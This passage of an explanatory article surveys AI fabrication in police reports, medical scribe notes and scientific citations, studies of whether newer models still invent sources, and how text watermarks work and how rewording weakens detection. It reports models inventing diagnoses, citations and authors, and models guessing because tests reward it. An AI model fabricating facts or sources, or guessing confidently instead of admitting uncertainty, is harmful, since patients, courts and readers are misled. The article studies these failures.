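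The comparison works for responsibility, because the officer signs the report either way, but it works much less well for finding the source of an error. An officer who types a report alone is the source of every sentence in it, however many drafts they go through. With Draft One, software writes the first version, and only that version would show what the officer corrected or missed. If the department keeps the recording, a lawyer can still compare it with the final report, which would reveal a mismatch but not how it arose.

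EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether, and its investigation did not measure how often Draft One makes mistakes. An outsider would find that hard to measure. Measuring how often officers catch the errors requires the first drafts, which the usual process does not save.

Since 1 January 2026, California has required police agencies that use AI to write all or part of an official report to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. Under the same law, Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, the report must disclose that AI was used, and the officer who prepared it must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true.

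While the bill was still before the legislature, EFF noted that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with it. Keeping the draft lets a lawyer who suspects that the software introduced a confession find out by comparing the draft with the final report. It doesn't make the final report accurate, and someone still has to ask for both versions.

### The patient who did not have diabetes

Doctors' offices use AI in much the same way. An *AI scribe* records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Related tools summarise letters and older records. In a British case involving one of these tools, the error can be traced unusually clearly from the AI to the patient.

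In 2025 a man in London was invited to a diabetic screening, though he didn't have diabetes. Fortune reported in July that his medical record contained a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. According to the summary, he had type 2 diabetes and had gone to hospital with chest pain, probably caused by heart disease. He had actually had tonsillitis. The summary also listed medication for the diabetes and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road in "Health City".

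The surgery told Fortune that a member of staff who summarised records had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The surgery called this a one-off human error. That fairly describes the last step, but the original mistake came from the software, which had made up an illness.

The invented diagnosis then apparently triggered the invitation, as a real one would have. A system that invites patients with diabetes would probably not check the hospital's address. The error came to light because the patient received a letter. An invented allergy or old heart condition might have stayed in his record for years, until a doctor chose a different drug because of it.

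### Are people's notes any better?

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-generated medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of the sentences and classed 44 per cent of those as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The omission rate, which covers relevant information missing from the notes, was higher, at 3.45 per cent.

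These low rates are per sentence, and a note has many sentences. If a note has 30 and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36 per cent, and the chance of a major one is about 18 per cent. As with references, errors probably cluster, so the true share of affected notes may be lower. The results also combine 18 experimental set-ups, some much better than others. The best had fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. The study came from Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe.

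In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), Erin Palm and colleagues collected two notes for each of 97 patient visits, one from an AI scribe and one that an expert had written from the recording. Reviewers who didn't know which was which found hallucinations in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of the human ones. They rated the overall quality as nearly equal, and preferred the AI note somewhat more often. Palm and several colleagues worked for Suki, which sells AI scribes, though the result on hallucinations was unfavourable to its product.

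The human notes in that comparison were better than a patient can normally expect, since a busy doctor doesn't write from a recording. For *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Saul Weiner and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to see 36 physicians, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. Of the 105 resulting notes, 90 per cent contained at least one error. The physicians left out 455 findings and wrote down 181 that never came up in the visit, or about 1.7 invented findings per note. These results make it hard to argue that AI brought false statements into a previously reliable record, but they don't prove that AI scribes are more accurate than doctors, because the researchers counted errors differently from Asgari and Palm.

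The AI figures also describe drafts, while Weiner's describe finished notes. A doctor who edits an AI draft well will remove some of its errors. In a 2025 randomised trial of two AI scribes at the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues found that doctors reported occasionally noticing clinically significant inaccuracies, but their answers leave out any they missed.

How many errors editing removes depends on who does it. In a 2018 study of notes that doctors had dictated to speech-recognition software, Li Zhou and colleagues found errors in 7.4 per cent of the words. The rate fell to 0.4 per cent after professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and to 0.3 per cent in the notes the doctors signed. Nearly all of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose whole job was to check the text. An AI scribe usually sends its draft straight to a doctor who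 adopted the software to save time.

Patients who see their notes can catch some of the remaining errors. In a study published in 2020, Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed American patients who had online access to their records. Of the 22,889 who had read a note, 21 per cent reported a mistake, and about two-fifths of those considered it serious. Nobody verified these reports, and patients can be wrong about medical details. But a patient knows whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes, which the next doctor to open the record may not know.

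## How do invented references spread through science?

Unlike a police report or a medical note, a scientific paper typically cites dozens of earlier works, and public databases list most of the real ones, so researchers can use software to search millions of papers for invented references. Later authors also cite the invented works, which then start to look established. This has hardly happened with the invented court cases.

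### Counting references that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit so far, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections. Three hold preprints, which are papers posted before other experts have reviewed them: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the team used a random tenth of its recent papers.

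Software took the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1 per cent of the titles. Many of the rest were non-academic sources or titles that the software had copied badly. A language model removed the non-academic sources and corrected the titles, which left 1.54 per cent. The team searched for these in Google Scholar and counted any that were still missing as unmatched.

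An unmatched reference may be perfectly real, such as an obscure book or an article with a badly misspelled title. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't try to judge individual references. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they treated that earlier rate as the normal level of error. Leaving out the regression they used to estimate it, the calculation is

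$$h_t = u_t - u_0$$

where u_t is the share of references that match nothing in month t, u_0 is the share expected from the years before chatbots, and h_t is the share they attribute to hallucination.

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in share of papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
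| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is when AI tools that search for literature and supply references became common. For all of 2025, they estimate about 147,000 invented references in the four collections. Their data ended in August, so about a third of that year is a projection.

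The two right-hand columns show that most of the growth is in papers with only a few invented references, although SSRN also has some growth in papers full of them. This fits an author who accepts a mostly sound list from a chatbot and doesn't notice the bad entries. If a few fraudsters were mass-producing worthless papers, we would expect a large rise in papers full of invented references. A few bad entries are also hard for a reviewer to notice. If two of a paper's 50 references are invented and a reviewer looks up five at random, the chance of missing both is about 81 per cent.

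Inexperienced authors were more likely to cite invented work. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers cited invented work had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than last-named authors on comparable papers. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the others, so the people most prone to this error are no longer a minor source of papers.

The evidence that AI caused the increase is its timing and a correlation of 0.44 across fields between AI-assisted writing and unmatched references. The method can't show that a chatbot invented any particular reference. It also assumes that the normal level of error would have stayed the same without AI. If researchers now cite more material that the databases don't cover, the calculation will count some of it as hallucination.

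Other limits lower the estimate. The audit checked only titles, so it could not catch misrepresented sources or real titles with invented authors. The Google Scholar step also accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so an invented article that has been cited often enough counts as real.

### A much smaller count of medical papers

The second big audit came from Maxim Topaz, whose own manuscript had gained a fabricated source while an AI tool was polishing it. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* in May, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) examined 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the papers.

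The share of papers with fabricated references rose quickly. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), it was one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate was higher in review articles, which is worrying because other researchers use reviews to find sources.

The CIDRAP news report *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gave a larger figure for the rise, a 12-fold increase from 2023 through 2025. The per-paper figures show only a sixfold increase to 2025 and a tenfold increase to early 2026. The 12-fold figure must be based on a different period or unit, perhaps references instead of papers.

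Topaz counted papers and Zhao counted references, so Topaz's "one in 277" and Zhao's 0.27 per cent can't be compared directly. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 per cent means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. Zhao's estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the total that Topaz found in three years.

Most of this gap probably exists because Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed number, which identifies articles in the main medical database. HealthDay (2026) reports that this excluded 23 per cent of all references. An invented article has no PubMed number, so the team could count it only if a person or program had given it another article's number. We would therefore expect most invented references to be among those excluded.

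As Practical Neurology notes, the team also estimated how often its software wrongly flagged real references, but not how many invented ones it missed. The team couldn't establish the cause, which might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, or paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers). The Lancet letter is good evidence of a steep rise, and its method can identify particular papers with invented references, which Zhao's can't. But the letter very likely understates how common invented references are.

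### What happens when people look them up

Smaller studies in which people checked the suspicious references themselves don't depend on Zhao's baseline. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that were run by or linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers then searched for the cited works by hand.

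They confirmed an invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28 to 2.59 per cent between those years, and was 3.7 per cent at the last of the six conferences. These are minimum figures, because the software checked only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue. Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that final checks for the ACL's 2026 conference found non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

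Other parts of computing show the same pattern. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked papers from four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no references with invented or substantially reworded titles in the 2021 papers, but found 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) confirmed 3 invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when they affected 2.3 per cent of papers.

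Hand-checking is essential, because nine out of ten papers that Sakai's software flagged had no confirmed invented references. İlter (2026) reports in *The 17% Gap* that software classed 17 per cent of 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI as "phantoms". But 78.5 per cent of these phantoms were real papers whose details the software had garbled while reading the PDF files. Only 48 references, or 0.9 per cent of the total, seemed to be pure inventions.

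İlter also used the 17 per cent figure to predict how quickly the literature would decay. If a share p of references goes bad each time one generation of papers cites the previous one, the share of good references after t generations is (1 − p)^t. Half the references are bad after 3.7 generations if p is 17 per cent, but only after about 77 if p is 0.9 per cent. The model assumes that nobody corrects bad references. İlter has since retitled the paper "Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?".

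### Past the moderators and the reviewers

Zhao and colleagues also tracked invented references through two stages where someone might have stopped them. The first was arXiv's moderation, which screens papers before they go online. In 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators rejected, the rate of invented references had reached 2.2 per cent by August 2025, far above the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. The team estimates that 78.8 per cent of invented references still got through moderation.

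For the second stage, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found the versions that journals later published. The published versions still contained 85.3 per cent of the preprints' invented references. Reviewers may do somewhat better than this suggests, because the sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected. We can't multiply the two percentages to get an overall survival rate, since they come from different collections.

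Publishing in a higher-impact journal gives limited protection against invented references. The top tenth of journals by scientific impact had markedly fewer of them and the bottom tenth markedly more, with no clear trend in between. Editors cite invented references too. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that credited real scholars with articles they had never written. One of them, John Skrentny, said he had never submitted an article to the journal named in the reference.

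Journals rarely correct a paper's references after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the 2,810 papers his team flagged remained uncorrected, so journals had acted on about 45. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a paper for which Copilot had been used to format references.

Asking a language model to format a reference list is riskier than it sounds, because the model writes every entry out again and can change or replace one in the process. Ordinary reference software fills in a template from stored details, so it can repeat a mistake but won't make up a source. Deloitte also attributed the errors in its Australian report to formatting.

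### The article that Ben Williamson never wrote

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits an academic journal, received a manuscript that cited him as the author of "Education governance and datafication", supposedly published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) says he never wrote the article, though he has published in that journal and works on all three subjects in the title. When he searched online, he found the same title credited to him and Nelli Piattoeva in a different journal, dated 2022. He had written with Piattoeva before, but they hadn't written this article.

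The article also had an entry in Google Scholar, with 43 citations. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how an article that doesn't exist can get one. Google Scholar tries to match each reference in the papers it covers to a document. When it finds no match, it sometimes creates an entry from the reference itself, marked "CITATION". These entries are useful for old books that exist only in print, but an invented article can get one too, with a title, authors and a citation count.

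The entry then misleads people who try to check the reference. Many researchers assume that anything listed in Google Scholar exists, according to Information Matters, and 43 citations look like strong confirmation. The missing abstract and text ought to be a warning, but many genuine older works lack them too. Tay, a librarian, points out that Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex don't appear to create such entries, so this is Google's choice rather than something every academic database has to do.

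A chatbot may not have made the original error. Tay found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and thinks some of the errors were probably human, such as a typo or two real articles merged into one. But these papers came from very poor sources, so their dates may also be wrong. Bienz found no invented titles in the 2021 papers, which suggests that such errors were rare in respectable venues, although people have always made some.

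It is also unclear how many later authors copied the reference from one another. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study by Dirk Spennemann, who found that the versions recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Nearly 30 per cent of the cases in the 137 papers he examined were duplicates. The rest varied, which suggests that chatbots invented the article many times. If someone asks for a source on data and school governance, Williamson and Piattoeva are plausible authors and "Education governance and datafication" is a plausible title.

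### Copied lists and trained models

Researchers were copying references from one another long before AI. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about a fifth of authors read the papers they cite, while the rest probably copy the references from somebody else's list. Sakai and colleagues found an invented 2024 conference paper on tricking chatbots that had its own Google Scholar entry, and at least two later papers cited it. In another case, a wrong identifier for a real paper spread to hundreds of later citations.

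So an author can pass on an AI error without using AI. Many researchers import entries from Google Scholar into their reference software, and they may not know that a model was involved in creating one. For this reason, Sakai and colleagues argue against automatically punishing authors for an invented reference. Such a reference still shows that the author didn't open the source.

How much copying adds to the total depends on how often it happens. Suppose that each invented reference leads on average to R copies in later papers, each of which leads to R more. If R is below 1, a single invention eventually produces

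$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

references in all. If one in ten gets copied, copying adds only 11 per cent to the total, but if one in two does, it doubles it. If R is 1 or more, the number keeps growing. None of the audits estimates R. Zhao and colleagues did find that references to works that exist only as citations in Google Scholar have become much more common since 2024, in all four collections. A few famous phantoms could have a very large R while most inventions are never cited again.

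The other possible route is training. Developers train language models on many of the same open-access papers, so Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's invented references. Tay doubts that this matters much, because any one invented reference is a tiny fraction of the training data, but he knew of no study that had tested it. Both could be right about different references, since a model is unlikely to memorise one that appears once but more likely to memorise one that appears in dozens of papers. When Spennemann examined ten AI-generated essays on the subject, one reference exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson phantom. The model may have seen that version before, or it may have put the same pieces together again.

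Models can also pick up an invented reference through a web search, without being trained on it. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson article. It replied that the article existed and pointed to a journal's web page, but that page was another paper citing the article. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Web search seems more important than training for now, since one web page is enough to cause the mistake.

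### Does it matter if the claim is true?

Many invented references are probably attached to true statements. Authors need references for background sentences that any specialist would accept, and a chatbot asked to support such a sentence will often give a wrong source for a correct fact. The wrong source doesn't affect the paper's own experiment. Sakai and colleagues stress that the conferences accepted the affected papers for their substantive contributions. On this view, an invented reference is an embarrassing error that a correction can fix.

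This is reasonable for a familiar claim, where the main harm is that people waste time looking for the source. But readers often follow a reference because they don't know whether the claim is true. Topaz and colleagues write that when the study doesn't exist, readers, reviewers and policymakers can't evaluate the evidence. Even a true claim may be of little use without its source. A doctor who reads that a drug reduces pain also needs to know by how much, in which patients and compared with what.

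Invented references can also make a true claim look better established than it is. If a sentence cites one real study and two invented ones, the reader may think three teams reached the same result. A systematic review, which collects the data from every study on a question, has some protection, because an invented study has no data to collect. An author who writes a general overview from other people's summaries could easily repeat the claim with all three references.

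Some invented references also credit real people. On arXiv, the real researchers named in these references had on average 69 per cent more publications than those named in comparable real references. A few false citations make little difference to any one career, but taken together, false citations favour researchers who are already prominent.

The greater concern is that an invented reference casts doubt on the rest of the paper. An author can't have read an article that doesn't exist, and may not have read the others from the same chat. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers also leaned towards prominent authors, which suggests that AI chose some of those too. The paper could misrepresent any of them, and neither of the two large audits was designed to detect that.

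Neither audit checked whether the claims supported by invented references were true, so nobody can say how many of those references did serious harm. The author is in the best position to check a claim. If it is true and well known, a real source should be easy to find, so difficulty finding one is a reason to doubt it.

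## Will better models end the problem?

Developers have since replaced many of the models behind these cases. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT in early 2023, and the model that filled in Jeff Hancock's references dates from 2024. If newer models no longer invent sources, much of the problem could disappear without anyone becoming more careful.

The best evidence on whether better models will end the problem comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026). The two Stanford researchers repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained by September 2026, and they classed the finding as expired if a fifth or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired and another 17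 had weakened.

One outdated finding was about fake references. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write brief literature reviews on various topics, then looked up each reference. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55 per cent of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still invented them. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing that the best models' rate of fake citations is at or approaching zero.

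Errors can persist after a finding is labelled "expired". A fifth of 55 per cent is 11 per cent, so this finding could be given that label while about one citation in nine was still fake. The two named models did much better than that. But Queen and Zou classed hallucinations about niche subjects as only weakened, and people often turn to a chatbot because a subject is obscure.

### Finding a source for somebody else's sentence

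*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published two months earlier, reported much worse results. The team took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper in four large indexes. More than half of the 24,518 responses were fabricated. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent of theirs.

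GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are newer than anything Topaz tested, so part of the gap may be real progress. The tasks also differ. A model writing a literature review can choose works it knows well and build its sentences around them. In Topaz's test, the model had to find a source that fitted a sentence somebody else had written. For 50 of the 69 passages, the reference in the published paper was fabricated, so some passages may have had no obvious source.

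Topaz's task is closer to what went wrong in practice. Schwartz wanted cases for an argument he had already chosen, Hancock's bullet points had gaps marked "[cite]", and Deloitte's team asked AI to complete draft citations. But the models in this test had no web search, which many chatbots now use, so the rates are probably higher than a careful user of a good chatbot would see today.

### Free models, small models and old studies

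An intermediary may not be using one of the best models. Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who sorted court errors into five kinds, gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, a statistically significant worsening.

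Drafts in the test had about ten citations each, so if errors are independent, a rate of 6.57 per cent would put at least one invented case in about half of the drafts. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less familiar ones, which take longer to check. The test stops at GPT-5.1, so it doesn't measure how the free models of late 2026 perform.

A model's size also matters. Wherever Topaz and colleagues tested several models from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest references to real papers with a working identifier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such a reference in 34.6 per cent of its responses, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 13.1 per cent. Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral, never gave one and fabricated 98.4 per cent of its references. Small models are cheap to run, which makes them attractive for software that processes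 a lot of text.

Slow publication makes current models look worse than they are. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes newly published studies of models that developers had already replaced. Turner cites an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" but tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The journal had received the paper in December 2025.

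Publication also takes time. An article printed in 2026 may contain references that a chatbot supplied in 2025, so invented references would keep appearing for a year or more after models stopped producing them. The rise that Retraction Watch reported in medical papers with invented references, to one in 277 in early 2026, is therefore weak evidence about models released since.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

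Web search lets a model find a source instead of recalling one, and it removes many errors. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured this in February with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model added two follow-up questions to each, to imitate a real conversation. The models had to cite a source for their factual claims, and an automated judge looked up the sources and checked whether they supported the claims.

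Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best but still hallucinated in about 30 per cent of cases. Without search, its rate was about 60 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 53.8 per cent without search to 38.2 per cent with it. Both models date from late 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The benchmark's questions are deliberately hard because the best models had nearly mastered easier tests, so 30 per cent is not the error rate of an ordinary chat. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 Thinking with web search was right 95.1 per cent of the time.

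The research questions give the more useful result because they let us compare the judge's two checks: whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

| Model | Source doesn't exist | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

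Search made both kinds of error less common, but fabricated references fell much more sharply. With search, unsupported claims outnumbered missing sources by about four to one for Opus 4.5 and eight to one for GPT-5.2. This makes sense because search gives the model a real page to cite, but the model still has to report its contents correctly. It can misrepresent the source by adding a plausible detail that isn't there, and readers are less likely to notice this kind of error.

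Legal research tools had the same weakness from the start. Companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters connected language models to their own databases of real cases, which should make an invented case very unlikely. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study first released in 2024, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale gave three of these tools about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. GPT-4, without a legal database, did so on 43 per cent. The companies have had two years to improve these products, so the old rates no longer describe them, but a database of real cases can't by itself stop a model from misreading one.

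Invented web addresses are a simpler problem, and one that software can mostly fix. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten models and research agents. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The rate ran from 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 per cent for the "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. Those reports averaged 113 links, so a typical one would have contained about 15 invented addresses. (The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed.)

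Rao and colleagues measured only dead links for three models, two of them newer. Dead links, which include links to real pages that have since disappeared, made up 4.2 per cent of links for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then gave the same models a small program to test links before finishing an answer. In that experiment, GPT-5.1's dead links fell from 16 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and the other two models also ended below 1 per cent. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had just flagged. Even when the program works, it confirms only that a page exists.

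Some references now contain a new kind of error, in which the paper is real but some of its listed authors are invented. When the models tested by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper with a working identifier, they nearly always gave the right journal and year, but only about half of the author lists were correct. In the incorrect lists, typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found real papers in about 77 per cent of responses, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7 per cent of those references and Sonnet in 28.7 per cent. Topaz's team did not test whether the papers supported the passages, so a paper could have been misrepresented even if every detail of its reference was correct.

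### Knowing more and still guessing

A model can improve by learning more facts or by declining more often to answer questions it would get wrong, but a newer model doesn't always do both. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience with 6,000 expert-level questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

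In April 2026 GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, the best score so far. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to the newsletter karozieminski. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all questions and declined only about 6 per cent. Opus 4.7 must have given fewer wrong answers, since they could make up at most 36 per cent of the test.

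This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that developers train models for tests that reward guessing. However, the figure of 86 per cent is not the share of GPT-5.5's answers that were wrong, and most people ask easier questions than these.

Models are most likely to guess when they have only a little information about a subject. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about things the researchers had made up, but hallucinated far more about real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers. They think a few fragments in the training data are enough to trigger an answer but not to make it correct.

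Some developers have made progress in getting models to decline when they can't give a reliable reference. Claude Opus 4.8 declined for this reason in 52.1 per cent of its responses to Topaz and colleagues. It had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2 per cent of all responses. But 21.3 per cent of the references it did supply were fabricated, compared with 13 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined. Frequent refusals are also inconvenient. Someone with a deadline may ask another model, and all but one of the other 25 rarely declined.

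### When better models lead to more errors

Even a large improvement in models doesn't guarantee that fewer errors reach readers, because people may use the models more and check them less. As a made-up example, suppose that people take a million references from models in a year, that 5 per cent are false, and that somebody catches four out of five of the false ones. Developers then make the models ten times more reliable.

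| Situation | References | False | False ones missed | Errors reaching readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 million | 5% | 20% | 10,000 |
| Better models, same habits | 1 million | 0.5% | 20% | 1,000 |
| Use also grows fourfold | 4 million | 0.5% | 20% | 4,000 |
| Checking also declines | 4 million | 0.5% | 60% | 12,000 |

If the error rate falls by a factor *k*, use grows by a factor *g*, and the share of errors that nobody catches grows by a factor *s*, the number reaching readers rises when

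$$g \times s > k$$

In the last row, *g* is 4 and *s* is 3, and their product of 12 outweighs the tenfold improvement. For misrepresented sources, *k* is likely to be smaller. On HalluHard's research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's missing sources by a factor of 5.5 but its unsupported claims by a factor of only 2.8. A threefold growth in use would cancel the gain on unsupported claims.

People are likely to check less as models improve, because checking will seem increasingly pointless. At the lower error rate, someone who looks up five references would find nothing wrong 98 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent at the old rate. The self-interested intermediary in the earlier example would save time by checking only if readers exposed more than two in five faulty documents, up from one in 15.

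How much this matters depends on how good the checking already is. In science, the checks made after a paper first appears online remove few invented references, since about 85 per cent of those in Zhao's preprints survived into the journal versions. If journals stopped checking entirely, *s* would be only about 1.17, and a tenfold improvement in models would still reduce the number of invented references in print unless authors took more than eight times as many references from models. An increase that large seems unlikely in biomedicine, where Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of papers already showed signs of AI-assisted writing at the end of 2025. However, authors who now use AI only for their prose could start using it for references too.

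Careful organisations have more to lose if better models lead them to check less. A law firm's lawyers might now miss one false citation in 20. If a new model produced a tenth as many false citations, but the lawyers relaxed and missed half of them, the same number would get through.

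## Can a watermark show readers where text came from?

Even if better models don't stop errors from reaching readers, it would help to know which text came from a model. Often nobody can find out, even when a judge orders an explanation. Some developers now try to solve this with a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in generated text that software can later recognise. Because the pattern is in the choice of words, it stays with the text when somebody copies it, unlike the notice in a chat window.

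### Green words and red words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out a scheme that is fairly easy to follow. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermark changes the scores just before the draw:

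1. Software converts the previous token into a number.
2. That number determines a random-looking division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same number always produces the same division.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token, and the process starts again from there.

The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green word when several words would do equally well. But it is too small to stop the model from writing a red word when only that word will do, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

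To detect the mark, a second program goes through the finished text, rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model, only the rule for making the lists, which a developer can protect with a secret key. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will hit green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count lies above that:

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1 - g)}}$$

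T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which happens in about 3 of every 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

Suppose the two lists are equally long, so g is 0.5, and a model writes 200 tokens, of which 130 are green. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 4.2 and the text passes the test. A colleague then rewords half of it. The untouched half still has 65 green tokens and the reworded half has about 50 by chance, for a total of about 115. The table shows how this and two other ordinary events change the score.

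| What happened to the text | Tokens | Green | z | Ordinary texts scoring this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| A colleague reworded half of it | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | about 1 in 60 |
| Somebody put 40 tokens of it on a slide | 40 | 26 | 1.9 | about 1 in 35 |
| Somebody pasted all of it into a human-written document | 2,000 | 1,030 | 1.3 | about 1 in 11 |

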